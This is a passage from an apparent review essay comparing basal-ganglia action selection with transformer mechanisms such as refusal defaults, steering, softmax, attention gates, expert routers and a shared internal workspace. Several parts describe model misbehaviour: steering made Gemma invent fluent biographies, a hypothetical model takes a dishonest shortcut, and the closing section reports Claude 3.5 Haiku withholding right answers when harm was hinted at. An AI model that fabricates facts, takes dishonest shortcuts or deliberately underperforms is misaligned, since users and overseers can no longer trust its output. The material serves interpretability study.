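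Recognition had a strong effect in the one model that declined. On a set of athletes, Brzezinka shifted Gemma-4-12B's activity along the average difference between familiar and unfamiliar names. Shifting it toward unfamiliar for famous athletes raised the share of questions the model declined from 24 to 100 per cent. Shifting it toward familiar for obscure and invented athletes lowered that share from 73 per cent to zero, and the model then made up fluent biographies. Random shifts of the same size ruined the text instead. Familiarity is only part of the explanation, because the model declined more than half the time for real people and only 3 per cent of the time for cities.

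One small model seems to have the opposite default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined the other 147, all of which concerned events after its training data ended. Kazei searched 32,768 features and found one that produces the usual opening of a refusal, "As of my knowledge cutoff", but none that marks a made-up answer. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines only when cued.

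Kazei groups Gemma 2 with Claude as a model that declines by default. This fits poorly with Che and Li's finding that Gemma 2 2B declined 33 per cent of questions about entities it did not know. Kazei also puts Llama 3.2 3B in this group because it declined 97.5 per cent of the questions about recent events that it did not answer correctly. That rate could equally come from a strong response to recent dates. To identify the default, researchers would need to know what the model does when no cue favours answering or declining.

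### Whether release supplies the answer

In the basal ganglia account, release permits an action whose details come from elsewhere. The experiment with Batkin's name fits this idea. Strengthening recognition stopped the apology but added no information about Batkin, so the model still had only its general tendency to name a sport. The question about Jordan activates both that general pathway and one specific to Jordan that favours basketball.

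Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score for declining is 8 minus the strength of recognition, but never below zero. The word "sport" gives basketball a score of 3 and chess a score of 3.2, and Jordan's name adds 6 to basketball's score.

| Question | Recognition | Decline | Basketball | Chess | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | Declines |
| Jordan | 8 | 0 | 9 | 3.2 | Basketball |
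| Batkin, recognition added | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3.2 | Chess |
| Jordan, recognition removed | 0 | 8 | 9 | 3.2 | Basketball |

In the third row, release lets through the strongest available answer, which is only a guess. Raising recognition to 16 would not change the result, because no support for declining remains.

In the fourth row, basketball wins even with the default fully active, whereas a closed gate in the basal ganglia robot would have blocked it completely. The default supports a rival response, declining to answer, which a strong enough answer can outscore. This could be why inhibiting the "known answer" features only sometimes made Claude sound unsure about Jordan.

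Kazei's experiments on Qwen3-1.7B also separate the model's permission to answer from the content of its answer. For 30 questions of each type, Kazei pushed the model's activity toward or away from declining just before the first word of the reply.

| Original response | Pushed away from declining | Pushed toward declining |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% still correct | 57% still correct |
| Wrong | None declined | 30% declined |
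| Declined | 53% wrong, 40% still declined | 100% still declined |

Removing the tendency to decline mostly produced wrong answers, which suggests that the model had not been hiding knowledge. This is weak evidence, though, because all the declined questions were about events after the training data ended. Pushing the model to decline questions it had answered correctly was more informative. Many of its replies still gave the correct answer, even though 63 per cent began like a refusal.

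Ferrando and colleagues studied attention heads in Gemma 2 that copy facts from a name to the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. These heads normally attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention to known names as well, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it. The recognition signal can therefore affect both whether Gemma answers and how much it retrieves about the subject.

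### The four tests

On the first test, inhibition at rest, Claude 3.5 Haiku comes closer to the basal ganglia than any of the attention heads do. Features that are active in every conversation support its default of declining to answer. But the default depends on the conversation format, since the model guessed "Pickleball" in plain text. Lindsey and colleagues also inferred the default from connections in only a few graphs. It is a product of training, and other chat models lack it, whereas tonic inhibition in the basal ganglia evolved very long ago.

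The second test is whether release works by inhibiting an inhibitor. The "known answer" features do inhibit the "can't answer" features. But the "can't answer" features support an apology, which holds back "Basketball" only by competing with it for the next token. As in the tea and coffee example, promoting one response has the same effect on their relative probabilities as inhibiting the other. Researchers could check whether recognition does anything besides inhibit the "can't answer" features by silencing those features in the question about Jordan and then inhibiting the "known answer" features. If recognition works only through disinhibition, inhibiting the "known answer" features should not change the answer. The attention heads in Gemma suggest that it might.

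Claude's default only partly passes the third test, which requires a separate selector. The model still produces an answer when researchers switch the default off, so the pathways that name sports do not depend on it. But the default affects only whether the model answers, and the choice between basketball and chess happens elsewhere. The GPR model has a channel for every action, whereas Claude seems to have a single brake on all answers. This makes the default more like the subthalamic nucleus in Frank's model, which delays every response at once, although conflict activates the subthalamic nucleus and Claude's default is on from the start.

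The default also differs from a basal ganglia selector in timing, because the selector can stop an action already under way. A transformer computes each token in one forward pass through its layers and cannot take back a token it has written. The default can act again at the next token, but by then the reply has begun. When Kazei forced Qwen3-1.7B to begin with the opening words of a refusal, about a third of its replies to questions it had got wrong became real refusals, the same share as when Kazei changed its internal activity.

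The fourth test is a common scale, and recognition does come in degrees. The "known answer" features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan, and strengthening them more had a larger effect. But they seem to measure how familiar the subject is, whereas salience would measure how much support each answer has. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to weaken the default, even though no particular paper had good support as an answer.

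A better signal may exist elsewhere in some models. In an earlier Gemma chat model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature related to uncertainty that tended to be more active before wrong answers than before correct ones. Given one answer of each kind, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73 per cent of the time. The researchers had excluded every question the model declined, so the model had answered in every case, even when the feature was active.

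## Whether a transformer has a central selector

Claude's default of declining does not choose between answers, so a central selector for answers or larger behaviours would have to be somewhere else. The candidates are the softmax at the output, the attention weights, the routers in some newer models, and an internal workspace that many components share.

### The softmax at the output

Every transformer has one central selector by design. At the end of each step, every token in the vocabulary has a logit on the same scale, and only one token goes into the text.

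The softmax also has the form that Bogacz and Gurney derived for the basal ganglia. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability, taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives:

−ln pᵢ = −zᵢ + ln(sum over k of exp(zₖ))

This becomes their equation for the output of the basal ganglia when evidence totals replace the logits. In their account, the subthalamic nucleus supplies the second term, which is the same for every token. In the tea and coffee example, with logits of 4 and 3, the second term is 4.31, so the output is 0.31 for "tea" and 1.31 for "coffee". When the suppressing head lowers the logit of "tea" to 2, the second term falls to 3.31, and the outputs become 1.31 for "tea" and 0.31 for "coffee".

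The parallel is an inference from the two formulas, and the two systems use the result differently. An animal that requires a probability of 95 per cent keeps gathering evidence until an option reaches it. A language model has to produce a token immediately, however close the logits are. A separate program either samples a token from the probabilities or takes the most likely one. If it takes the most likely one, the softmax makes no difference, because the token with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

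The softmax does not adapt to the situation either. It has no learned parameters, and the matrix that produces the logits stays the same after training. The program can divide every logit by a setting called the temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. Changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the factor by which the cortex multiplies the evidence in Bogacz and Gurney's circuit, but the setting comes from outside the model.

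A more serious limit is that the softmax makes tokens compete, rather than behaviours. Suppose a model gives "Basketball" a probability of 40 per cent, and "Sorry" and "Unfortunately" 30 per cent each. If the program takes the most likely token, the model answers the question, because the 60 per cent probability of starting a refusal is split between two competing tokens.

Feedback in a transformer is also much narrower than in the brain. In extended models of the basal ganglia, releasing a channel strengthens that channel's own input through the cortex. A transformer's softmax affects later steps only through the chosen token, which has the same word vector whether its probability was 40 or 99 per cent. Later steps can use attention to read the model's earlier internal states, as Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language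 Models* (2026), and those states may hold traces of the rejected words. But a layer can read only what earlier layers produced, so no layer reads the final logits.

### Attention as a learned gate

Each attention head also uses a softmax to set its attention weights. The head computes a key for every position and a query for the current one, and positions whose keys better match the query get more attention. As in the name task, a weight near zero works much like a closed gate.

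Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, asked whether a transformer would learn to use attention in this way. The group included Michael Frank, who had earlier studied both the subthalamic brake and working memory. They started from a theory of working memory in which separate clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex hold separate items. The basal ganglia and thalamus open an input gate to let a new item into a cluster, and an output gate to let a stored item affect the response.

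The task is adapted from a memory task that researchers use with people. The model must track two registers, each holding one symbol. At every step it sees an instruction to store or ignore, a register name and a symbol, and it must say whether the symbol matches the one already in that register. If register 0 holds symbol 4 and the model sees "store, register 0, symbol 5", the right answer is "different", and the register then holds symbol 5. If the instruction is "ignore", the answer is still "different", but the register keeps symbol 4.

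The transformer had two layers, each with two attention heads, and no MLPs. The analysed version, trained on 100,000 sequences, answered every test question correctly. Its first layer gathered the parts of each step into one position, and the second layer then attended to the relevant earlier step.

| Earlier steps | Share of second-layer attention |
|---|---|
| With a "store" instruction | 86.8% |
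| With an "ignore" instruction | 0.4% |
| About the register in question | 92.5% |
| About the other register | 3.3% |

To test whether the keys act as input gates, Traylor and colleagues replaced the keys for a stored step with keys from a sequence in which the instruction was "ignore", leaving the content that the heads could copy unchanged. In every test case, attention moved away from that step and the model's answer changed to match the altered instruction. They then tested whether the queries act as output gates by changing which register the query specified. Attention moved to the symbol in the other register, and the model compared the new symbol with that one. No change to a query made the model attend to an ignored step.

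This is good evidence for a gate separate from the content it controls, as in the basal ganglia account. But the gate controls access to memory, and the instruction specifies which items to ignore, so the model never has to compare how strongly two actions are supported. The experiment also leaves open whether the mechanism would work with more registers or with symbols the model did not see in training.

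A transformer also does not always learn this gate. When the researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting points, 5 reached perfect accuracy and the other 15 scored between 94 and 99.99 per cent. They gave each model the two tests, one replacing only the key of the stored step and the other replacing only the final query. Three of the five perfect models passed both tests less than halfway through training. Many of the imperfect ones failed, with success rates as low as 49 per cent. The best simple shortcut the researchers tried is only 80 per cent accurate, so the failing models must have learned something better, but apparently not this gate.

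The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 suggest that a similar mechanism can develop in a model trained on ordinary text. They also change queries to control what the model reads from the prompt, and they do this for one kind of choice.

### Routers in mixture-of-experts models

Some transformers have an explicit selector inside their layers. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single MLP in a layer with many, called experts, and adds a small router that sends each token to only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters without using them all on every token.

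In a common design, the router computes a score for each expert from the current residual stream and passes the scores through a softmax. With four experts and scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The Switch Transformer, a 2022 design, runs only the highest-scoring expert and multiplies its output by its weight, here 0.61. Because the other three do not run, they cannot interfere with the selected expert.

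In form, the router in a mixture-of-experts model is closer to a central selector than anything else in a transformer, because it is a separate component that compares all the experts on one scale. But it receives no salience signals from the experts. It scores them from the token's representation before any of them runs. Designers also usually train the router to spread tokens fairly evenly so that all the experts are used, whereas an animal has no reason to divide its time evenly between feeding and escaping.

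A router also differs from the basal ganglia in what it selects. It chooses which sets of weights, called experts, will process one token in one layer, and each such layer has its own router. A model with 40 of these layers makes 4,000 routing decisions in a reply of 100 tokens. Some experts could come to matter more for declining a question than for answering it, and routing would then affect that behaviour, but the router would still not be comparing declining with answering.

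Seol (2026) makes a related objection in *The Giant Hippocampus*. The experts share one structure and differ only in their weights, so a router selects which copy processes a token, not which kind of computation to perform. Seol calls this "clone partitioning".

Gated attention is another built-in mechanism. Some newer models multiply the output of each attention head by a learned gate, whose value lies between 0 and 1 and is recomputed for every token. This resembles the robot's gating, except that the robot's gates all depend on one comparison of saliences. The gate values in these models do not have to sum to a fixed total, so the model can open all the gates at once, and they do not by themselves settle a conflict.

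### Whether control needs its own structure

Seol argues more broadly that transformers lack the structure executive control requires. A transformer repeats one kind of block, while brain regions differ in their cell types, layers and connections. In the brain, control of action depends on loops from the cortex through particular nuclei and back. Seol compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a region that links items in memory, and proposes connecting it to a separate gate modelled on the basal ganglia. On this view, plain self-attention retrieves information well but has no separable part that selects which action to release.

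The memory experiment weakens this argument, because some of its models learned a gate in an architecture made of identical blocks, which shows that blocks with the same design can take on different functions during training. Still, other models reached high accuracy without passing the gating tests, which gives the argument some support. If a designer needs a gate every time, building it in may be safer than relying on training to produce it.

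One of Seol's own examples shows how hard it is to infer function from structure. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used neuroscience methods to study the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,510 transistors that ran early video games. They disabled transistors one at a time and found some that stopped one game but not the others. These transistors carried out general operations that only one of the games used, so it would be wrong to call them "Donkey Kong" transistors. Seol concludes that researchers need a theory of which structures perform which functions. But a transformer's repeated blocks cannot show that it has no selector if even a complete wiring diagram cannot reveal what a chip computes.

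### Which heads a task depends on

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads that matter to a task by attaching a gate to every head in a trained model. Each gate, added only for the experiment, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies one head's output. The researchers froze the model's weights and adjusted the gates to make the correct text as probable as possible.

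A gate might stay open because the task needs the head or because the head makes no difference. The gates were fitted twice to separate these cases, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close.

| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | Open | Open | Performance falls |
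| Interfering | Closed | Closed | Performance improves |
| Irrelevant | Open | Closed | Little change |

An interfering head differs from a suppressing head, because a head that lowers a wrong answer's score would count as facilitating, and one that promotes a wrong answer would count as interfering.

Nam and colleagues tested four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They found that 63.0 per cent of heads were irrelevant in syntax tasks and 64.6 per cent in common-sense tasks. Mathematics used more of the model, with 52.6 per cent of heads facilitating and 39.0 per cent irrelevant. Switching heads off changed performance in the direction expected from their labels.

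They repeated the fitting ten times for each model and task, from different random starting points. The labels often changed, even though the model was the same. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Task | Facilitating in every fit | Facilitating in at least one | Interfering in every fit | Interfering in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% | 0–0.2% | 51–59% |
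| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 57–75% | 0–0.6% | 22–56% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% | 0.1–1.3% | 14–47% |

Whether a head helps or hinders therefore depends partly on which other heads are active. The researchers conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each able to do the task. This fits distributed competition better than the idea that most heads have one fixed role and a single controller directs them.

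These results do not rule out a small selector. The largest of the four models has 1,024 heads, so the 1.4 per cent that syntax tasks always need is about 14 heads, while the S-inhibition group in GPT-2 had only four. A selector with backups could also go undetected, because no single copy would be necessary in every fit. Since each gate keeps one value for a whole task, the method cannot distinguish a head that chooses an answer from one that supplies its content.

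A variant of the method compares instructing a model to do a task with showing it examples of the same task. Nam and colleagues found that these rely on separable sets of heads, and that they could suppress one set without disrupting the other. The two sets could in principle compete when an instruction and the examples disagree. The experiment shows that gates imposed from outside the model can select between them, but it does not identify a gate inside the model that does so.

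### A shared internal workspace

A selector might also act on an internal format that many components use, regardless of which heads are involved. Global workspace theory, originally a theory of consciousness, describes such an arrangement in the brain. Many specialized processes run in parallel, and a few of their results enter a shared workspace that the rest can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts an image that comes to mind with the circuits that adjust a reader's posture unnoticed. In the theory, the workspace is small and potential contents compete to enter it. Whatever controlled entry would be a good candidate for a central selector.

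Gurnee and colleagues looked for a workspace in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, with a method they call the Jacobian lens. A small change to the residual stream in a middle layer alters the final stream at the same position and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens then scores every token like this:

token scores = output matrix × J × residual stream

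A high score means the stream contains something that tends to make the model output that word, now or later. J-space is the researchers' name for the content they can describe with a few of these word directions.

The J-space can hold intermediate steps that never appear in the text. When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time. Many components can also use the same content. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, including ones about months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled.

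In one experiment, the model did something close to choosing between actions. The prompt included a series of earlier choices that ended in A and a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model then had to repeat A or switch to B. The prompt named both strategies, but only the appropriate one was strong in the J-space. When the researchers swapped the "repeat" and "switch" directions, the model's choice flipped. The J-space therefore held the result of a selection, and later layers acted on it. The components that compared the two strategies could have been anywhere earlier in the model.

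#### Evidence of competition

The J-space has limited capacity. About 25 word directions are active at a time, and they never account for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity. Several directions often express one idea, so fewer separate ideas are active. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens detected only about six of them at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

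The readout's contents also change quickly. After a list of eight animals, one colour word filled the readout with colours. In longer lists, the words of one category stayed until a new category appeared, then disappeared within a few words. This looks like the persistence and clean switching that Redgrave and colleagues wanted from a selector, although the change in the text could be causing the switch.

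To test for competition more directly, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a word that was partly one country and partly another:

input = (1 − α) × vector for country B + α × vector for country A

The experiment varied α from 0 to 1 in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the mixed word. In the early layers, the model's activity changed roughly in proportion to the mixture. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity stayed close to its pattern for one country or the other and switched sharply at a particular value of α. Even the most ambiguous mixtures usually ended up close to one of the two patterns.

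This switch is sharper than selection in the GPR model, which partly releases both actions when the competition is close. But a sharp switch does not require a separate selector, since the network in which feeding and drinking inhibit each other also turns a small lead into a complete win. The switch also appeared in the language model's activity as a whole, not only in the J-space, and the competitors were two readings of a word rather than two actions.

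Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) raised this issue in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited responses. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote with their colleagues that the first draft had not established competitive, all-or-none entry into the workspace. Experiments added later partly answered them, including the one with mixed countries. In another, the model could represent two concepts at the same word, but it had difficulty with multi-step arithmetic while also representing an unrelated concept.

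#### Suppressing a word by representing it

Dehaene and Naccache prompted a test of suppression. The model read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one.

Removing the "France" direction from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was instructed to name the word or avoid it. Removing the direction from the earlier workspace layers barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. Suppressing the word therefore seems to require an early representation of it. Like copy suppression, this suppression is reactive rather than tonic.

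#### What bypasses the workspace

Much of what the model does seems to bypass the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Removing the ten strongest directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. Accuracy on questions with a hidden intermediate step fell sharply, and to near zero when the researchers removed the directions across the widest range of layers. The model could still classify text and find answers in a passage. It also did much better on mathematics problems when it wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

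A selector that acted only on the J-space would therefore miss some behaviour. Similarly, Redgrave and colleagues expected parts of the brain other than the basal ganglia to make some selections. But the basal ganglia may help to select well-practised habits, whereas in the model, routine tasks depend least on the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that specialize in carrying J-space content from one position to another. They removed the top 1 per cent of these heads in the workspace layers. In the worst-affected layers, only 67 per cent of the lens's highest-ranked words stayed near the top, compared with 86 per cent when they removed random heads from the same layers. Yet the model's most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads. These heads distribute content after it has entered J-space, and removing them leaves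 most of the model's choices intact, whereas removing a central selector should disrupt them.

#### What lets content in

Something must control what enters the J-space, because its contents change with the task even when the text stays the same. When the model only had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in the right places, but no line lengths appeared in the J-space. When it had to say how long a line was, the number appeared there, and changing that number changed the answer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a process like selective attention controls entry, but they have not identified the mechanism.

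A transformer may have no single selection mechanism. In their part of the commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are unusually accessible, but are not yet convinced that these form a single stream. Different representations might become accessible through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. They consider the evidence from the specialized heads inconclusive, because average scores could hide heads that each carry only part of the J-space.

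Neel Nanda, who reproduced the core findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, offers an explanation that doesn't require a central selector. If many circuits produce a concept such as "basketball" and many others use it, it is efficient for all of them to represent it in the same direction. Training could create this shared format by rewarding circuits that can use one another's output. The format would let a central selector compare candidates, but it would be just as useful to components that compete directly.

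## What each picture implies for competing values

So far, the competitors inside language models have been words, facts and interpretations of a name. An agent may also have conflicting values, such as honesty and kindness. The outcome depends on whether both values influence the agent's response or a separate mechanism lets only one of them do so.

### Values as bids

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values compete in this way. In their theory, a value is a "shard", an influence on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that particular contexts activate. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes the theory.

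Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile activates the person's reward system, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the idea of telling a joke or meeting the friend. After many such events, the person develops a friendship shard, which becomes active in similar situations and favours plans that involve friends.

Several shards can be active at once and favour different plans, a conflict that Pope and Turner describe as bidding. A child's juice shard bids for plans that the child expects to lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that do not. Bidding is a metaphor for making a plan more or less likely, so a shard need not be a small agent with its own beliefs. The child still needs one coherent plan, and the theory has no equation for how the bids produce it. The bids could add up, or a selector could compare them.

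Some critics accept most of shard theory but say that neuroscientists and writers on multi-agent models of the mind had already proposed its main ideas. Others dispute its claim that genes cannot specify values directly, because twin studies find that political attitudes are partly heritable. Defenders reply that genes can affect how well parts of the brain learn, so mathematical ability is probably heritable too, even though no gene encodes mathematics. The bigger problem for a comparison with language models is that shards have no precise definition. The theory does not specify how many neurons make up a shard or where one shard ends and another begins, so researchers cannot yet count the shards in a network or measure their bids.

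### Bids to the basal ganglia

Shard theory closely resembles an account of the lamprey in *The Hungry Brain*, by the neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Guyenet On Motivation* (2018) quotes the account at length. In Guyenet's account, each small region of the lamprey's pallium, which corresponds to the cerebral cortex, is responsible for one behaviour. The region gathers the information that sets how strongly it bids for that behaviour, and carries the behaviour out if the basal ganglia release it. A nearby predator produces a strong bid to flee and a weak one to build a nest. Guyenet thinks human motivation works similarly, with many more options.

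Extending the account from movements to motives has some precedent. Redgrave and colleagues proposed in 1999 that the basal ganglia resolve conflicts over cognitive as well as motor resources.

Guyenet's best evidence that many motives pass through one system comes from cases where that system fails. Mice without dopamine barely moved. When researchers replaced the dopamine, the mice ate, drank and ran about until it wore off. A man called Jim had abulia, a loss of spontaneous motivation that usually follows damage to the basal ganglia and connected circuits. He ate only when someone prompted him, and sometimes kept lifting his spoon for two minutes after his plate was empty. These cases show that many behaviours depend on a shared system, but a system that only supplied vigour or urgency could fail in the same way.

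Alexander points out that the bidding account doesn't explain why Adderall, which raises dopamine, particularly helps people do effortful things such as writing a term paper. If dopamine only lowered a threshold that all bids share, it should make every behaviour more likely.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*, Alexander proposes that three processes supply evidence to the basal ganglia: a tendency to stay still, a habit of repeating whatever brought reward, and conscious reasoning about what to do. In this theory, dopamine represents confidence in the evidence. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex, where much of the conscious reasoning happens, so reasons to study become more convincing relative to the habit of playing games. The theory could also explain why many people with alcoholism stop drinking only when the case against it becomes overwhelming,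 since weaker evidence doesn't outweigh an unusually strong habit.

Alexander presents this as an alternative to explanations of willpower as conflict between subagents, parts of the mind with their own goals. Kaj Sotala's *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* discusses how such parts can produce coherent behaviour without a fixed hierarchy. Many ways of combining preferences fail to produce a consistent order. For example, suppose one subagent ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so pairwise voting never settles on a plan. Adding numerical bids avoids this problem because each plan gets a single total.

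Sotala, whose model also has subsystems that send bids to the basal ganglia, doubts that the two accounts differ much, since in both, numbers for and against an action combine before the person acts. Other critics reject the word "subagent" because it encourages people to treat parts of themselves as enemies or negotiating partners. They argue that competing motor programmes would explain the same conflicts.

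In Steven Byrnes's account, noble and base motives are two kinds of plan that the same brain generates and evaluates, rather than the products of a noble part of the brain and a base one. People resolve a conflict between them by finding a way of thinking about one plan that makes it more attractive.

These accounts are arguments from existing neuroscience, and the disputes about basal ganglia output also apply to the bidding versions. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* calls it a central question whether the basal ganglia pick a single action or adjust many movement pathways at once and leave the final selection to later areas. It favours the second view, under which bids need not produce an outright winner at the basal ganglia.

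### A maze-solving network with two goals

Turner and colleagues looked for competing goals in a small trained network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. It was more likely to reach the cheese when its route passed nearby.

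Turner and colleagues found eleven internal maps that tracked the cheese's position. They could partly redirect the network to a location they chose by editing these maps. They also computed the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the network largely ignore the cheese, but adding it had little effect.

The study is an early demonstration that a trained network can have more than one goal and that context affects which one it pursues. Several maps carried overlapping information about the cheese, which fits distributed competition. But the network was not a transformer, and the experiments did not test whether a later part of the network compared the two goals.

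Turner and others then applied the same method to language models, adding a direction to a model's internal activity. This later work includes the experiments that made Gemma decline questions and Llama ignore its prompt. Che and Li found in Gemma that a strong push can exaggerate a direction's normal effect, which is a reason for caution about the maze network too.

### The same conflict in two systems

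Suppose that a student is choosing between homework and a computer game. Reasoning about grades pushes toward homework with a strength of 3, and habit pushes against it with a strength of 2. If the pushes add like contributions to a logit, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the probability of homework is:

1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73

If the teacher extends the deadline and the push toward homework halves from 3 to 1.5, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the probability of choosing homework falls to 0.38. A winner-take-all selector always chooses the option with the larger strength, so it chooses homework when the strengths are 3 and 2, and the game when they are 1.5 and 2.

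| Push toward homework | Probability of homework if pushes add | Winner-take-all choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | Homework |
| 2.5 | 0.62 | Homework |
| 2.1 | 0.52 | Homework |
| 1.9 | 0.48 | Game |
| 1.5 | 0.38 | Game |

When pushes add, a small change in a value's strength has a small effect. At a total of 1, strengthening the first push by 0.1 raises the probability of homework by about 2 percentage points. In the selector, weakening the push from 3 to 2.1 has no effect, but weakening it from 2.1 to 1.9 reverses the choice. Someone who tested only the change from 3 to 2.1 could wrongly conclude that the value's strength does not matter.

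How often an agent makes each choice may not reveal which system it uses. If the strengths in the selector fluctuate at random, it sometimes chooses the game even when homework is stronger on average. If those fluctuations follow a Gumbel distribution, the selector chooses homework with exactly the probabilities in the middle column. Conversely, a program that always takes the most likely option turns an additive total into an all-or-nothing choice. The GPR model falls between these extremes because it partly releases both actions when they are closely matched.

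### What happens to the value that loses

If the pushes from competing values are added together, the losing value still affects the outcome. Suppose a model has to comment on a poor essay, and honesty and kindness each push for or against three replies.

| Reply | Honesty | Kindness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt criticism | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Tactful criticism | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Empty praise | −3 | 2 | −1 |

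Honesty's highest bid is for blunt criticism, and kindness's is for empty praise. Tactful criticism has the highest total and gets a probability of about 95 per cent. A selector that let only the stronger value through would compare honesty's highest bid of 3 with kindness's highest bid of 2, and the model would criticize the essay bluntly.

A selector that compared the totals would choose tactful criticism. The basal ganglia robot works more like this. Its hunger and fear both contribute to the salience of each action, and the selector compares actions, so fear can affect the choice without its own channel. Shard theory is also closer to this, because its shards bid for plans.

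A central selector for actions doesn't imply winner-take-all competition between values, because the values may combine before the selector acts. But compromise has limits. Tactful criticism works because one reply can serve both values, whereas an animal can't usefully feed and drink at the same time, and the robot got stuck when its behaviours mixed.

### Inspecting and changing the balance

With a central selector, an inspector could read the saliences of all the competitors in one place, including those that lost, but this would not show how separate values had combined to produce each salience. If pushes add with no selector, the inspector has to find every important component. If ten components each contribute 0.3 to a push of 3, for example, finding one reveals only a tenth of the push.

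Changing the outcome also works differently. Suppose a developer wants a model to stop taking a dishonest shortcut. One value pushes toward the shortcut by 3 and another pushes against it by 2, so the model takes it 73 per cent of the time. To reduce this to 1 per cent, the developer has to add a push of about −5.6. If an unusual situation later doubles the first push to 6, the total becomes −1.6, and the model takes the shortcut 17 per cent of the time.

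Even the lower rate may be too high. A model with a 1 per cent chance of taking the shortcut at each opportunity has a 63 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 100 independent opportunities. A fully closed gate would prevent the shortcut every time, at either strength. But a selector like the GPR model opens a gate when the action's salience is high enough, so the developer would have to hold the gate shut or limit the salience.

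Distributed competition is resistant to a single fault only when many components contribute. Losing one of the ten components above lowers the probability of the shortcut from 73 to 67 per cent, but if a single component supplies the whole opposing push, losing it raises the probability to 95 per cent.

A central selector adds another risk because a fault in it affects every choice that passes through it, whereas an error in one value's salience may reverse a choice. In the basal ganglia account, an animal with too little release cannot start moving, and one with too much cannot ignore a touch. Backup selectors could reduce the risk, but they would make the system harder to inspect.

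### Adding a new value

Suppose training adds a third value that pushes against homework with a strength of 1.5. If the pushes add, the total falls from 1 to −0.5 and the probability of homework falls from 0.73 to 0.38. A selector that compares 3, 2 and 1.5 still chooses homework, so the new value has no visible effect, though it may control behaviour later if the other two weaken.

A new value in an additive system can also upset choices it was not meant to affect. Ten new values, each with a push of 0.3 in a random direction, would typically shift the total by about 0.95, enough to move a probability of 0.73 anywhere between about 0.51 and 0.88. A selector avoids many such small shifts, but each new value must use the same scale as the rest. A value that scored 30 where the others would score 3 would win almost every contest.

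A selector can also hinder learning. If an agent learns only from the results of actions it takes, and one value never wins, the agent can't learn whether that value's preferred action works. Some random variation would let weak values win occasionally. If the values' pushes are instead added together and the agent samples from the resulting probabilities, even a weak value sometimes changes what the agent does.

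In Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Alexander expects that adding abilities during training could produce something like weakness of will. An AI first learns quick reflexes for a task and later develops a planner, which may conflict with them. The Pythia models that learned to copy a name before learning to suppress it are a simple precedent for this order. Their later mechanism corrects the earlier habit without replacing it, but they do not show a planner or a conflict between goals.

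### Right answers withheld under pressure

In November 2025, Anthropic described an experiment that comes closer to a conflict between values. Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy dropped to 48.1 per cent.

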